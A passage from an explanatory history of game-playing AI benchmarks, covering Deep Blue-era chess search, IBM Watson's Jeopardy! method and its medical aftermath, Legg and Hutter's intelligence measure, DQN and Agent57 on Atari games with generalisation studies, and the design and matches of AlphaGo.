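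Code was also easy to share and alter. Minimax programs had separate parts, so a hobbyist could adjust the evaluation function without breaking anything else. Peter Jennings fit his 1976 Microchess into 1,024 bytes of memory, and a version for home computers sold more than 50,000 copies. Faster hardware then improved all these programs without any new ideas. The improvement was dependable, though less than the linear rise with processing power that Ensmenger describes, because each extra ply multiplies the work. A research group with a rival idea might have had to lose tournaments for years before it caught up.

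Ensmenger concludes that brute-force chess drew researchers away from more general and more theoretically productive work, and that it yielded few fundamental insights. He explains well how the field settled on one method. What the field lost by doing so is harder to establish, because nobody knows what selective chess programs would have achieved with another twenty years of attention. The people who had tried to write them were not hopeful. Joseph Hoane, a programmer on the Deep Blue team, told Horgan that techniques for mimicking human judgement had "failed miserably". Tournaments may have discouraged a promising approach, or their results may have accurately reflected that nobody yet knew how to make it work.

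### What chess research passed on

Some of the methods were useful outside chess. Alpha-beta works for any game in which two players take turns and can see the whole position, and programmers used it for checkers and Othello as well as chess. Chess programmers also developed iterative deepening, in which a program searches one ply ahead, then starts again and searches two, then three. The shallow searches take little time, suggest which moves to try first in the deeper ones, and ensure that a move is ready when the clock runs out. In 1985 the computer scientist Richard Korf adapted the idea to problems with no opponent, such as sliding-tile puzzles, where it saves a great deal of memory.

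Another technique was to work backwards from finished positions and store the correct result for every endgame with only a few pieces. The team that solved checkers in 2007 combined such a database with forward search to prove that perfect play leads to a draw.

These are real cases of method transfer, but the methods all help a program only to search a set of possibilities that somebody has already defined exactly. They don't help with deciding what the possibilities are, which was most of the difficulty with Janet and the lollipop.

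Chess also produced useful science outside tournaments. McCarthy cites Barbara Liskov, who showed that what chess books teach about winning certain endgames is how to tell whether one position improves on another, not a full procedure for winning. McCarthy thought that AI would need qualitative comparisons of this kind. He noted that a recent history of computer chess had ignored such work because it did not help win matches.

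The broadest lesson, which few people had wanted, was that a simple method with enormous computing power had beaten attempts to write down what experts know. Learning systems later repeated that result in many other fields. Ensmenger wrote that computer chess, unlike the fruit fly, never had a second productive period in research. That was fair at the time, but DeepMind's AlphaZero later taught itself chess with a method that also worked for Go.

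Public attention was a very bad guide to which of two programs developed by IBM researchers in the 1990s, Deep Blue and the backgammon program TD-Gammon, would matter more to later research. Deep Blue appeared on magazine covers, but most of its power came from chips that were useful only for chess. DeepMind later built on TD-Gammon, which had received little notice.

### How Watson answered a question

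By about 2007, IBM Research was looking for a new challenge. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, explain that it had to rival the scientific and popular interest of Deep Blue but also have clear relevance to the company's business. Companies keep much of their knowledge in ordinary documents, and a keyword search returns a list of popular pages when an employee may need one well-supported answer. The team chose the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*

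Three contestants compete on the show, and the host reads out clues on almost any subject. The first to buzz may answer. Contestants gain the clue's value for a right answer and lose it for a wrong one, so they need to judge whether they know the answer before they buzz. The team estimated that to compete with champions, a system would have to answer about 70% of the clues, get more than 80% of those right, and answer each within about three seconds.

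Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate the importance of confidence with two imaginary systems, each of which would get 40 of every 100 clues right if it answered them all. The first can tell perfectly which of its answers are correct, so if it answers only the 50 clues it is most confident about, it gets 40 right, or 80%. The second cannot tell at all, so its 50 are effectively a random choice. It gets only 20 right, or 40%, and could not win, whereas the first system could.

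Watson's method can be illustrated with a clue asking which planet shares its name with a Mozart symphony. The answer is Jupiter. The figures in the second and third steps come from MIT OpenCourseWare course notes.

1. **Analysing the clue.** Watson looked for the word that gives the type of answer, in this case "planet". It could also split a complicated clue into parts and answer them separately.
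2. **Generating candidates.** It ran many different searches of its stored text and collected about 200 possible answers.
3. **Filtering them.** A quick test estimated how likely each candidate was to be a planet. "Earth" did very well on this test and "the moon" less well. About 100 candidates went on to the next stage.
4. **Gathering evidence.** Watson searched again for passages about each candidate. Many texts mention Jupiter together with Mozart and a symphony, and few mention Earth in that way. According to slides by IBM Research (2010), more than 100 different analysis programs scored the evidence.
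5. **Ranking and deciding.** Watson multiplied each type of score by a weight and added up the results. It had learned the weights from about 25,000 old clues with known answers. A formula then converted the total *s* for the leading candidate into a probability, 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ). A total of 0 gives 50%, for example, and a total of 2 gives 88%. Watson buzzed if the probability was above a threshold, which depended on the state of the game.

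All this took about two seconds on 90 servers with 2,880 processor cores and 15 terabytes of memory, according to another presentation by IBM Research (2010). Watson had no internet connection because the human contestants didn't have one, the Computing Community Consortium (2011) reported from a talk by project leader David Ferrucci.

Watson covered far more subjects than SHRDLU or Deep Blue. In a sample of 20,000 clues, Ferrucci and colleagues found 2,500 types of answer, and the 200 most common covered less than half of the clues. Nobody could have written rules for each type, as Winograd had for blocks, so the team had to rely on methods that worked on ordinary text on any subject. Watson was still a narrow system. It could answer a short factual clue with a name or a phrase, but it could not follow a change of subject in a conversation or explain what it had just said.

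### From the quiz show to the hospital

Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two most successful contestants in Jeopardy! history, in a two-game match whose final episode aired on February 16, 2011. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000, and Rutter with $21,600.

Ferrucci and colleagues had already warned that a few games would not give a statistically meaningful measure of how well Watson answered questions, partly because contestants can bet heavily on certain clues. A machine can also press a buzzer very quickly and consistently, which has nothing to do with understanding the clue. IBM and the producers had also agreed to leave out clues with pictures or sound and clues that needed a spoken explanation from the host. Long runs of old clues were poorly suited to television but gave the team better evidence.

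IBM then applied Watson to medicine. In 2012 it began working with the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston on the Oncology Expert Advisor. According to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017), the system was meant to analyse the records of patients with lung cancer and leukemia to help doctors advise on care and match patients with clinical trials. The hospital shelved the project in late 2016.

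The university's auditors put the cost at more than $62.1 million (Becker's Hospital Review, *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*). They also found that the hospital had skirted the university's purchasing rules (The Cancer Letter, *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures*, 2017). University officials said they were still looking for partners to apply this kind of computing to cancer and that IBM could bid again (Xconomy, *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*).

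The audit covered procurement, so it is good evidence about how the hospital spent its money but much weaker evidence about the quality of Watson's advice. Moving Watson from *Jeopardy!* to medicine was probably going to be hard for a more basic reason. A *Jeopardy!* clue has one correct answer, usually already written down somewhere, and IBM had tens of thousands of old clues from which to learn how much to trust each kind of evidence. A doctor choosing a patient's treatment often has no agreed answer to check against, and learns only months later, if at all, whether another choice would have been better.

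IBM later spent about $4 billion on companies with health data and software, which it combined into a division called Watson Health. In January 2022 it agreed to sell most of that division's data and analytics products to the investment firm Francisco Partners. The companies didn't disclose the price, which press reports put at more than $1 billion. Much of what IBM sold had come from those acquisitions rather than the quiz project, so the sale reflects on IBM's business strategy as well as its technology. But Watson's name and reputation, which came from its television appearance, had unified the business.

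### Why institutions like public matches

In the 1970s, McCarthy found it hard to get support for chess as a test problem for AI research. He told a DARPA program manager that a student's program for finding checkmates would help programs recognize complex patterns in general. The manager accepted this but asked that the student not acknowledge the agency's support in his dissertation. McCarthy suspected that a researcher in a large company would find it easier to justify chess as publicity than as research.

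IBM's conduct fits that suspicion. The company wanted a popular success to follow Deep Blue and told its researchers to find one that would also suit its business. During Horgan's interview, IBM's publicist interrupted to call chess "the perfect model" for understanding parallel processing, in which many processors work on one problem, and for applying it elsewhere. Tan gave the same justification more soberly, and said the team would stop working on chess when it could learn nothing more from the game about parallel computing.

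A public match also spares funders from judging the research. Few executives or officials can tell whether a new search method is important, but all of them can understand that a machine beat the champion. This was especially valuable after the Lighthill report, when AI researchers badly needed to show progress. In 1980 the Fredkin Prize offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world chess champion. Researchers also used a match to answer Hubert Dreyfus, who had mocked the chess programs of the mid-1960s. They arranged for him to play one, and he lost. Ensmenger observes that the result made wonderful theatre but had no bearing on Dreyfus's broader argument about AI.

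The same pressure can damage the research. Slashdot's *Behind Deep Blue*, a review of Hsu's book about the project, reports that a program using his first new chip once had to win or draw an exhibition match for the project to continue. The team got it working with four hours to spare, and it drew. People in that position will sensibly choose whatever is most likely to win on the day, even if another approach would teach them more, so a schedule of matches is enough to produce McCarthy's racing flies.

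Publicity also leads other people to claim more than a team has demonstrated. Ferrucci and colleagues wrote that their challenge did not cover every aspect of question answering and would not settle the subject, but IBM promised in a 2011 video a system that could be "applied to all sorts of applications in the world". Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, quotes the video in *AGI Progress Report* and argues that successes like Watson's and AlphaGo's moved the field forward but also led some people to think the technology was more capable than it was. Journalists had made similarly broad claims about chess. In Time's *Kasparov Deep Blue Funk*, a columnist called the loss of a single game in 1996 "species-defining".

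A match is a severe test of whether the machine can win under its rules. It doesn't test the broader claims that people usually attach to a win, about medicine, business or intelligence in general. Those claims rest on the first-step reasoning that Bar-Hillel had criticised, and they need separate trials, such as the one MD Anderson had to pay for.

In February 1996, before Deep Blue had won, the forecaster Paul Saffo was already wondering what the new arbitrary measure would be. He suggested a computer that could play Go, or one that could fill in a tax form without getting its owner audited.

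## One learning algorithm for many Atari games

IBM had tailored Deep Blue so closely to chess, and Watson so closely to *Jeopardy!*, that a new contest needed a new machine. In the 2010s, some researchers kept the fixed rules and clear scores of earlier projects but wanted a single learning algorithm that could master many games without anyone adapting it to each one.

### Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence

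The new goal had a theoretical basis. Three years before Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind, he and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published a mathematical definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from the informal idea that intelligence is a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. If someone changed the rules of chess, they pointed out, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. Their formula is:

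Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- **π** is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is an environment, such as a game. It receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
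- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **Υ**, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weight 2^(−K) halves with every extra bit. It is 1/1,024 for an environment of 10 bits and 1/4,096 for one of 12 bits. An agent whose expected reward is 0.8 in the simpler environment and 0.4 in the other gains about 0.00088 from the two together, about 89% of it from the simpler one.

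The environments in E have to be weighted, because there are infinitely many and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favoured simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the data is the best. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

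Deep Blue scores low on this measure. It gets a very high reward at chess, but chess has a small weight and the machine can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Finding K requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those may never finish running, and no general method can determine which ones will stop (the halting problem). The measure is therefore a definition, and a practical test can only approximate it with a finite sample of environments.

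### Atari games as a sample of environments

One way to get a sample of environments is to generate them at random. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) generated random programs in a language with only a few symbols, used each as an environment, discarded those that ran too long, and averaged the agent's rewards. Short programs came up more often, so they counted for more in the average without separate weights. But the results for realistic agents depend on the language, because each language makes different kinds of environment easy to describe.

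Another way is to use games that already exist. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presented software that connects a learning program to games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The program receives the screen and the score and sends back joystick movements. More than 500 games came out for the console, including shooters, puzzles and sports. Bellemare and colleagues argued that a good test set should be varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to resemble problems that matter, and made by independent designers so that researchers can't build their own biases into it.

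Togelius explicitly connects this approach to Legg and Hutter. Since nobody can test a program on all possible problems, he suggests that a sizeable number of different video games might do instead. This replaces their infinite weighted sum with a finite average. It also restricts the environments to those with a small screen, a joystick and a score, which is a much bigger concession.

Researchers could also tune their methods to the games they knew. To limit this, Bellemare and colleagues tuned their own methods on five games and then tested them on 50 others picked at random from a list of 123. One method, which tried to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the first five games and much worse on the other 50.

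### How the deep Q-network learned

In February 2015 *Nature* published DeepMind's results for 49 Atari games. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) explains that DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, received only the pixels, the score and the list of available actions, and used the same network design and settings for every game.

The design came from the 2013 system that Mnih and colleagues had tried on seven games. The program reduced each frame to 84 by 84 grey pixels and gave the network the last four frames, because a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving. For each possible action, the network produced a Q-value, an estimate of the total future reward if the player took that action and played as well as possible afterwards. The program usually chose the action with the highest Q-value, but sometimes chose one at random to discover new possibilities.

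Suppose the game is Breakout, in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and the network gives "move left" a Q-value of 2.0. With made-up numbers, one step of learning goes like this:

1. The program moves the paddle left. The ball breaks a brick, for a reward of 1.
2. On the new screen, the network's highest Q-value is 1.5.
3. Later rewards count for a little less than immediate ones, so the program multiplies 1.5 by a discount factor, here 0.9. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35.
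4. The old estimate was 0.35 too low. Training adjusts the network's connections to move it part of the way towards the target, perhaps to 2.035.

In symbols, the target is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward, γ the discount factor, s′ the new screen and a′ any action available there. Training reduces the squared difference between the target and the old estimate. As in TD-Gammon, later predictions correct earlier ones, so real rewards gradually change the estimates for the actions that led to them.

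Learning from frames in the order they arrive causes trouble, since neighbouring frames are almost identical. The program's current behaviour also determines what it sees. If it tends to move left, most of its examples will come from the left of the screen, and its estimates can get stuck or diverge. To counter this, DQN used experience replay, which stored recent experience, up to a million frames in the 2013 version, and trained on random samples of it. Kumaran and Hassabis reported that performance deteriorated severely without it.

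### Forty-nine games and forty-nine networks

DeepMind compared DQN with a professional games tester on a scale where random play scores 0% and the tester 100%:

100 × (DQN's score − random score) ÷ (tester's score − random score)

If random play earns 10 points, the tester 110 and DQN 85, DQN's score is 75%. DQN scored above 75% in more than half of the 49 games and beat earlier machine-learning methods in 43. In Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball knocked out bricks from behind. DeepMind described the result as human-level control, which was generous, since DQN fell short of even 75% in a large minority of the games.

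*Game-TARS* (2025) points out that DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The same learning algorithm worked across all 49 games, but each trained player was as narrow as TD-Gammon. A network that had mastered Breakout had learned nothing about Pong, even though both games involve hitting a ball with a paddle.

DQN is partly general under Legg and Hutter's definition. Their agent starts in each environment without knowing which one it is, so a learning algorithm that starts afresh every time can count as a single agent. A trained Breakout network that has stopped learning is a different agent, and it would score poorly for the same reason as Deep Blue. However, their measure counts reward from the first move, whereas DeepMind reported how well DQN played after very long training. The AI researcher François Chollet later defined intelligence mainly by how efficiently a system learns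 unfamiliar tasks.

### Agent57 and the last few games

By 2019 the best algorithms, including DeepMind's MuZero, beat the human benchmark on 51 or 52 of a standard set of 57 Atari games. On the others they often learned almost nothing. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) highlighted two difficulties. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player may need hundreds of correct actions before the first reward, so an algorithm learning by trial and error has no feedback to learn from. In Skiing, missing a gate costs five seconds, but the penalty appears only at the end of the run, when it is hard to tell which action caused it.

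Agent57 gave itself a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. It learned 32 policies, or rules for choosing actions, which differed in how much weight they gave to novelty and how far ahead they looked. A setting called the discount factor determines how far ahead a policy looks. A value of 0.99 corresponds to about 100 steps, and 0.9999 to about 10,000. The longer view helps greatly in Skiing, but an earlier algorithm that used it on every game became unstable. Agent57 therefore tried different policies and increasingly chose the ones that scored best on the game it was learning.

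Agent57 was the first such system to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games. It passed the benchmark on 51 of them within 5 billion frames, but Skiing took 78 billion, which is about 41 years of continuous play at the console's normal speed of 60 frames a second. Later work considerably reduced the number of frames needed, though not equally for every game. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), a successor scored 861,781 on Asterix after 200 million frames, more than Agent57 scored after 90 billion. On Alien, it reached only about a sixth of Agent57's score.

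The benchmark was also somewhat forgiving. Badia and colleagues acknowledged that the human scores may understate what people can do, and for each game they reported Agent57's best average score from any point in training. They didn't think the result marked the end of Atari research. More importantly, Agent57 still learned each game separately, so beating the human scores on all 57 games didn't show whether an agent trained on one game could cope with a slightly different one.

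### Small changes to familiar games

Researchers at the company Vicarious AI had tested this with Breakout. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained a DeepMind algorithm called A3C on the standard game, then changed the layout without letting it train any further. They compared it with their own system, which learned rules of cause and effect about objects, such as which bricks give a reward when the ball hits them, and used the rules to plan. Average scores were as follows:

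| Change to the game | A3C, screen only | A3C, with object information | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Group of bricks that reappears elsewhere when hit | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

People have no trouble with changes like these, but the experiment is weaker evidence against A3C than it looks. A3C trained on only 200,000 frames, a fiftieth of what Mnih and colleagues had used in 2013, and its scores varied enormously from game to game. The results also omit its score on unaltered Breakout, so we can't tell how much of its poor play came from the changes. Schema Networks needed a ready-made description of the objects on the screen, though giving A3C similar information helped only somewhat.

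Later studies with other designs found the same weakness. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, tested DQN on alternative modes of the same Atari games and found that it had specialised too closely in the mode it trained on. Regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting the quirks of its training data, helped. Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *General Video Game AI*, reported results from a competition in which agents trained on two levels of a game, then played three hidden ones. A sample DQN agent scored 61.5 on a hidden level that closely resembled a training level, but −1 and 0.3 on the other two, about as badly as random play.

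*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) showed how ordinary training can hide overfitting, in which a system learns particular examples rather than anything that applies beyond them. The paper introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games in which software generates a practically endless supply of levels. In one experiment, the agent trained on the same levels in the same order every time, roughly as it would in an Atari game. It became competent at the early levels of most games, but when the researchers shuffled the levels and added new ones, they found that it had learned almost nothing about how to play in general.

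Newer agents can still fail when a game changes slightly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) introduced more than 200 variations on Atari games, including new colours and simplified rules. Most were trivial for people, but the agents often played worse, even when the change made the game simpler.

### Goertzel's objection and the value of variety

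Some press coverage of DQN repeated the reasoning that Bar-Hillel had criticised. A *Guardian* headline called the program a first step towards true AI. Ben Goertzel, a longtime AGI researcher, admired the engineering but disagreed in *Google DeepMind's new Video Game AI*. He argued that simple video games are so constrained that a program can master them while ignoring most of what a system in the real world would have to consider, so methods that succeed in them may fail in a richer setting. Using the same settings for every game did not rule out specialisation either, since developers could have tuned the whole system to games of that type. Goertzel wanted to see a system learn new domains, not just new games within one domain.

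All 49 games had a low-resolution screen, a joystick and a running score, and DeepMind had designed DQN for that combination. Kumaran and Hassabis hoped the technology might one day help an app plan a backpacking trip through Europe. Handling such a request requires language and a great deal of knowledge about the world, neither of which a system can learn by playing Breakout.

Experiments on Procgen partly answer this. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on unseen levels. With small sets, the agents overfitted in almost every game. Larger sets narrowed the gap between scores on training levels and unseen levels, although closing it took as many as 10,000 levels. Larger networks also did better on unseen levels. In many games, once the set was large enough, adding levels also improved scores on the training levels.

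So reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably produce players that only memorise. Much of the players' narrowness came from narrow training, and more varied training reduced it. But Procgen's new levels came from the same 16 games, with the same rules and kind of goal. The experiment therefore supports generalisation within a domain but doesn't address Goertzel's main demand.

The same pattern appears in machines that move through the physical world. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) reports that drone-racing programs trained on one track effectively memorised a single path. A program trained on varied tracks could race at high speed on a broad range of unseen ones, and its designers also flew a version of it on a real drone. On the main test tracks, it was only 14.52% slower than specialists trained for each track, and it could fly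 other tracks that those specialists could not.

### Single agents trained on many games

DQN trained a separate network for each game, but researchers have since built single networks that can play many. *Game-TARS* describes DeepMind's Gato as an influential early example. Gato converted images, text and actions into a common format so one network could learn very different tasks.

For a while it was unclear whether one network would have to play each game worse than a specialist. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) reports that a single agent, ScaleZero, learned 26 Atari games and achieved a higher average score than 26 separately trained networks. This is a real advance on DQN, which needed a separate player for each game. But ScaleZero's developers tested it only on games it had trained on, so the result shows that one network can hold many skills but gives much less evidence of how it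 would handle a new game.

*NitroGen* (2026) addresses new games more directly. Its developers collected 40,000 hours of gameplay video from more than 1,000 games, used software to work out which buttons the players had pressed, and trained a network to imitate them. On games outside its training set, NitroGen's success rate was up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than that of models trained from scratch. A gain of that size would raise a 25% success rate to 38%. Training on other games therefore helped the system with new ones, a benefit no DQN network ever got from another. The transfer was still only between games, and the system learned by imitating people rather than by pursuing a score.

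The problem remained open in late 2026. *Conflict-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation in Aligned Action Spaces for Cross-Game Generalization* (November 2026) describes an attempt to combine agents, each trained on a single game, into one agent for games none of them had seen. It groups the alternatives into imitating large collections of recorded play, prompting a model that already understands images and text, and training such a model with reinforcement learning in games. In the last two approaches, much of the agent's breadth comes from what the model learned before it played any games.

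## How AlphaGo beat a Go champion

While DeepMind was applying one algorithm to dozens of Atari games, it was also working on Go, a game programmers had struggled with for decades. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The rules are simple, but until late 2015 the best programs played only as well as strong amateurs.

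### Why chess methods failed at Go

A chess program searches ahead and scores positions, and both steps are much harder in Go. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, according to Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the paper that introduced AlphaGo. That makes roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible games, a number with more than twice as many digits as the number of possible chess games.

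Alpha-beta pruning helps less when there are so many moves. Even with perfect move ordering, a four-ply search with 250 moves per turn has to score 2 × 250² − 1 = 124,999 positions, compared with 2,887 in the earlier chess example. Each extra ply multiplies the work by about 16, the square root of 250, so a machine a thousand times faster could search only two and a half plies deeper.

The second difficulty was judging who was ahead in a game. Go stones are all alike, and counting them is far less informative than adding up chess pieces, because a large group may be about to be captured and a single stone may decide a fight fifty moves later. Tsang (2017), in *From AlphaGo to Artificial General Intelligence*, recounts Hassabis's explanation that it is harder to tell who is ahead in Go because chess is a game of destruction and Go is a game of construction.

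Programmers found a partial way around this in the 2000s. A Monte Carlo program finishes the game many times from the same position, using quick and partly random moves, and counts the wins. If White wins 60 of 100 such games, the program estimates White's chance of winning at about 60%. Gelly and Silver (2011) describe how Monte Carlo tree search improves on this by storing the results in a tree and steering later games towards the moves that have done best so far. Programs using this method reached strong amateur level, but partly random games often give a wrong estimate when a position depends on precise play.

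Neural networks offered a better way to judge moves. According to course notes from the University of Alberta, DeepMind and a group at the University of Edinburgh independently trained networks to predict experts' moves before AlphaGo existed.

### Learning to suggest moves and judge positions

AlphaGo used one kind of network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. The first, the policy network, gave every legal move a probability. Silver and colleagues trained it on about 28 million positions from games between strong players on an internet Go server, increasing the probability of whichever move the person had chosen. On positions that were not in its training data, it predicted the human move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier network.

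The team then improved a copy of this network through self-play, having it play about 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself. After a win, training made each of its moves in that game slightly more likely, and after a loss, slightly less likely. This rewards some bad moves, since a player can blunder and still win, but over many games good moves appear more often in wins. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without looking ahead, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, a Monte Carlo program that ran 100,000 simulations for every move.

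The value network learned to predict the winner from a position. When it was trained on every position from the human games, it memorised games instead of learning to evaluate positions, because neighbouring positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million games by self-play and trained the network on one position from each. The errors became 0.226 and 0.234, so the network was almost as accurate on new positions as on those it had trained on. Varied training also reduced overfitting in the Procgen experiments.

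### How the search chose where to look

The search joined the two networks. Before each move, AlphaGo ran a large number of simulations, which went roughly like this:

1. The program started at the current position and followed the most promising move, then the most promising reply, and so on until it reached the edge of the tree it had built so far.
2. It evaluated the position there in two ways. The value network gave an estimate between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). A much faster and cruder policy also played the game out to the end, which gave exactly −1 or +1. AlphaGo averaged the two numbers.
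3. It used the result to update the average value of every move along the path.
4. When a position had received enough visits, the program added it to the tree, and the policy network gave each legal move from there a starting probability.

"Most promising" had a precise meaning in the first step. The program chose the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P ÷ (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, P is the probability the policy network gave it, N is the number of times the search has visited it, and c is a constant. The second term is an exploration bonus that is large for moves with a high P and shrinks as the search visits them. The version that played Fan Hui also multiplied the bonus by the square root of the total visits to all moves from that position, so a move's bonus slowly grew while the search visited other moves.

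In this example with invented numbers, the policy network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. No move has any visits yet, so Q starts at 0, and c is 1. The table leaves out the square root.

| Visit | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | −0.40 |
| 2 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | B | +0.70 |
| 3 | −0.10 | 0.85 | 0.10 | B | −0.40 |

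The search tries A first because the policy network gives it the highest probability. Suppose the value network rates the resulting position at +0.2 but the quick playout ends in a loss. The average of +0.2 and −1 is −0.4, so A's score becomes −0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 2 = −0.1. The search then tries B, which does well, and tries it again. The second visit goes badly, perhaps because it explores a stronger reply. B's average falls to 0.15 and its bonus to 0.3 ÷ 3 = 0.1, but its score of 0.25 is still the highest, so the search would visit B next too.

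After thousands of simulations, AlphaGo played the move with the most visits, because a move gets many visits only if it keeps doing well. A high average result is less reliable, since a move with few visits can have one by luck.

Silver and colleagues measured how much each part of AlphaGo contributed by removing it. They used the Elo scale, on which a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games. All the AlphaGo versions in this comparison ran on one machine.

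| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Complete AlphaGo | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without the quick playouts | 2,177 |
| Without the policy network | 2,077 |
| Crazy Stone, the strongest rival in the test | 1,929 |
| Policy network alone, with no search | 1,517 |

Each part added hundreds of rating points, and the combination won 494 of 495 games against other programs. The search worked better with the original policy network, which imitated people, than with the stronger copy trained by self-play. The team explained that people consider a variety of good moves, whereas the copy had learned to concentrate on a single best one. Self-play helped AlphaGo mainly by producing the games used to train the value network.

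In its first match against a professional, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, because it selected which moves to examine, as McCarthy had wanted chess programs to do. Researchers still find the design instructive. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang*, Jang explains how to rebuild AlphaGo with modern tools. The episode's introduction calls AlphaGo the cleanest worked example of search, learning from experience and self-play.

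### The matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

AlphaGo first played a professional, the European champion Fan Hui, behind closed doors in London in October 2015. It won all five formal games, which the two sides had agreed beforehand were the only ones that would count. Fan won two of the five informal games, which allowed much less time per move. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016.

Fan was a 2-dan professional; the highest rank is 9 dan. Lee Sedol was a 9-dan player with 18 world titles, and many people considered him the best player of the past decade. AlphaGo played Lee in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016 for a prize of $1 million. Each player had two hours per game, followed by three one-minute overtime periods.

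*AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) is a running record of the match. Lee attacked hard in the first game, which was close, but he lost. He played more cautiously in the second, in which AlphaGo made the most famous move of the match, move 37. It placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would not normally play in that situation, and commentators at first thought it was a mistake. In his 2026 retrospective, Hassabis wrote that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

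Move 37 clearly went against what professionals had learned, though nobody can know whether it was, as HuffPost's *Move 37, or how AI can change the world* called it, a move that no human would ever think of. AlphaGo began by imitating people, but it could find the move because the policy network's probabilities only guide the search. If the search tries an unusual move a few times and the results are good, the move's average value can make up for the small bonus it gets from its low probability, and the search will keep returning to it.

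AlphaGo won the third game, which settled the match. Lee won the fourth. AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of that game, but Lee's 78th move was brilliant, and AlphaGo answered with a mistake. A search that spends most of its visits on moves to which a network assigns a high probability can miss a strong but improbable one, which may be what happened here. AlphaGo won the fifth game after 280 moves, for a final score of 4–1. Researchers later used very odd strategies to beat even stronger Go programs.

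Five games is a small sample, but AlphaGo won by a more convincing margin than Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov by a single point. A later version removed most of the remaining doubt in May 2017, when it won all three games of a match against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player.

### Whether the win came a decade early

DeepMind presented AlphaGo's success as a big surprise. Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought a win against a professional was at least a decade away. After the match in Seoul, Hassabis wrote that the win had come ten years earlier than many had predicted. Engelking made a stronger claim in *Discover*'s "Go, Go AlphaGo", writing that experts had considered even 2030 optimistic.

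The evidence for this is thin. Silver and colleagues cite three publications, from 2000, 2002 and 2014. A forecast in 2000 or 2002 that the feat was at least ten years away would have been correct. Only the 2014 publication, an article in *Wired*, could show that experts still expected a long wait shortly before AlphaGo. Rémi Coulom, who designed Crazy Stone, did make such a forecast there, and he was as qualified to judge as anyone.

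*AlphaGo and AI Progress*, which Brundage published the day before the match in Seoul, cites other experts who had disagreed. Early in 2015 he had asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved one form of poker, how long it would take to build a superhuman Go program. Bowling said five years at most. Someone who attended a gathering of game-AI experts around the same time said people there generally agreed that a concerted effort by a company like Google could speed up progress in Go. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated from the improvement in Go programs and estimated that they would overtake the best people in four years, which was off by only about a year.

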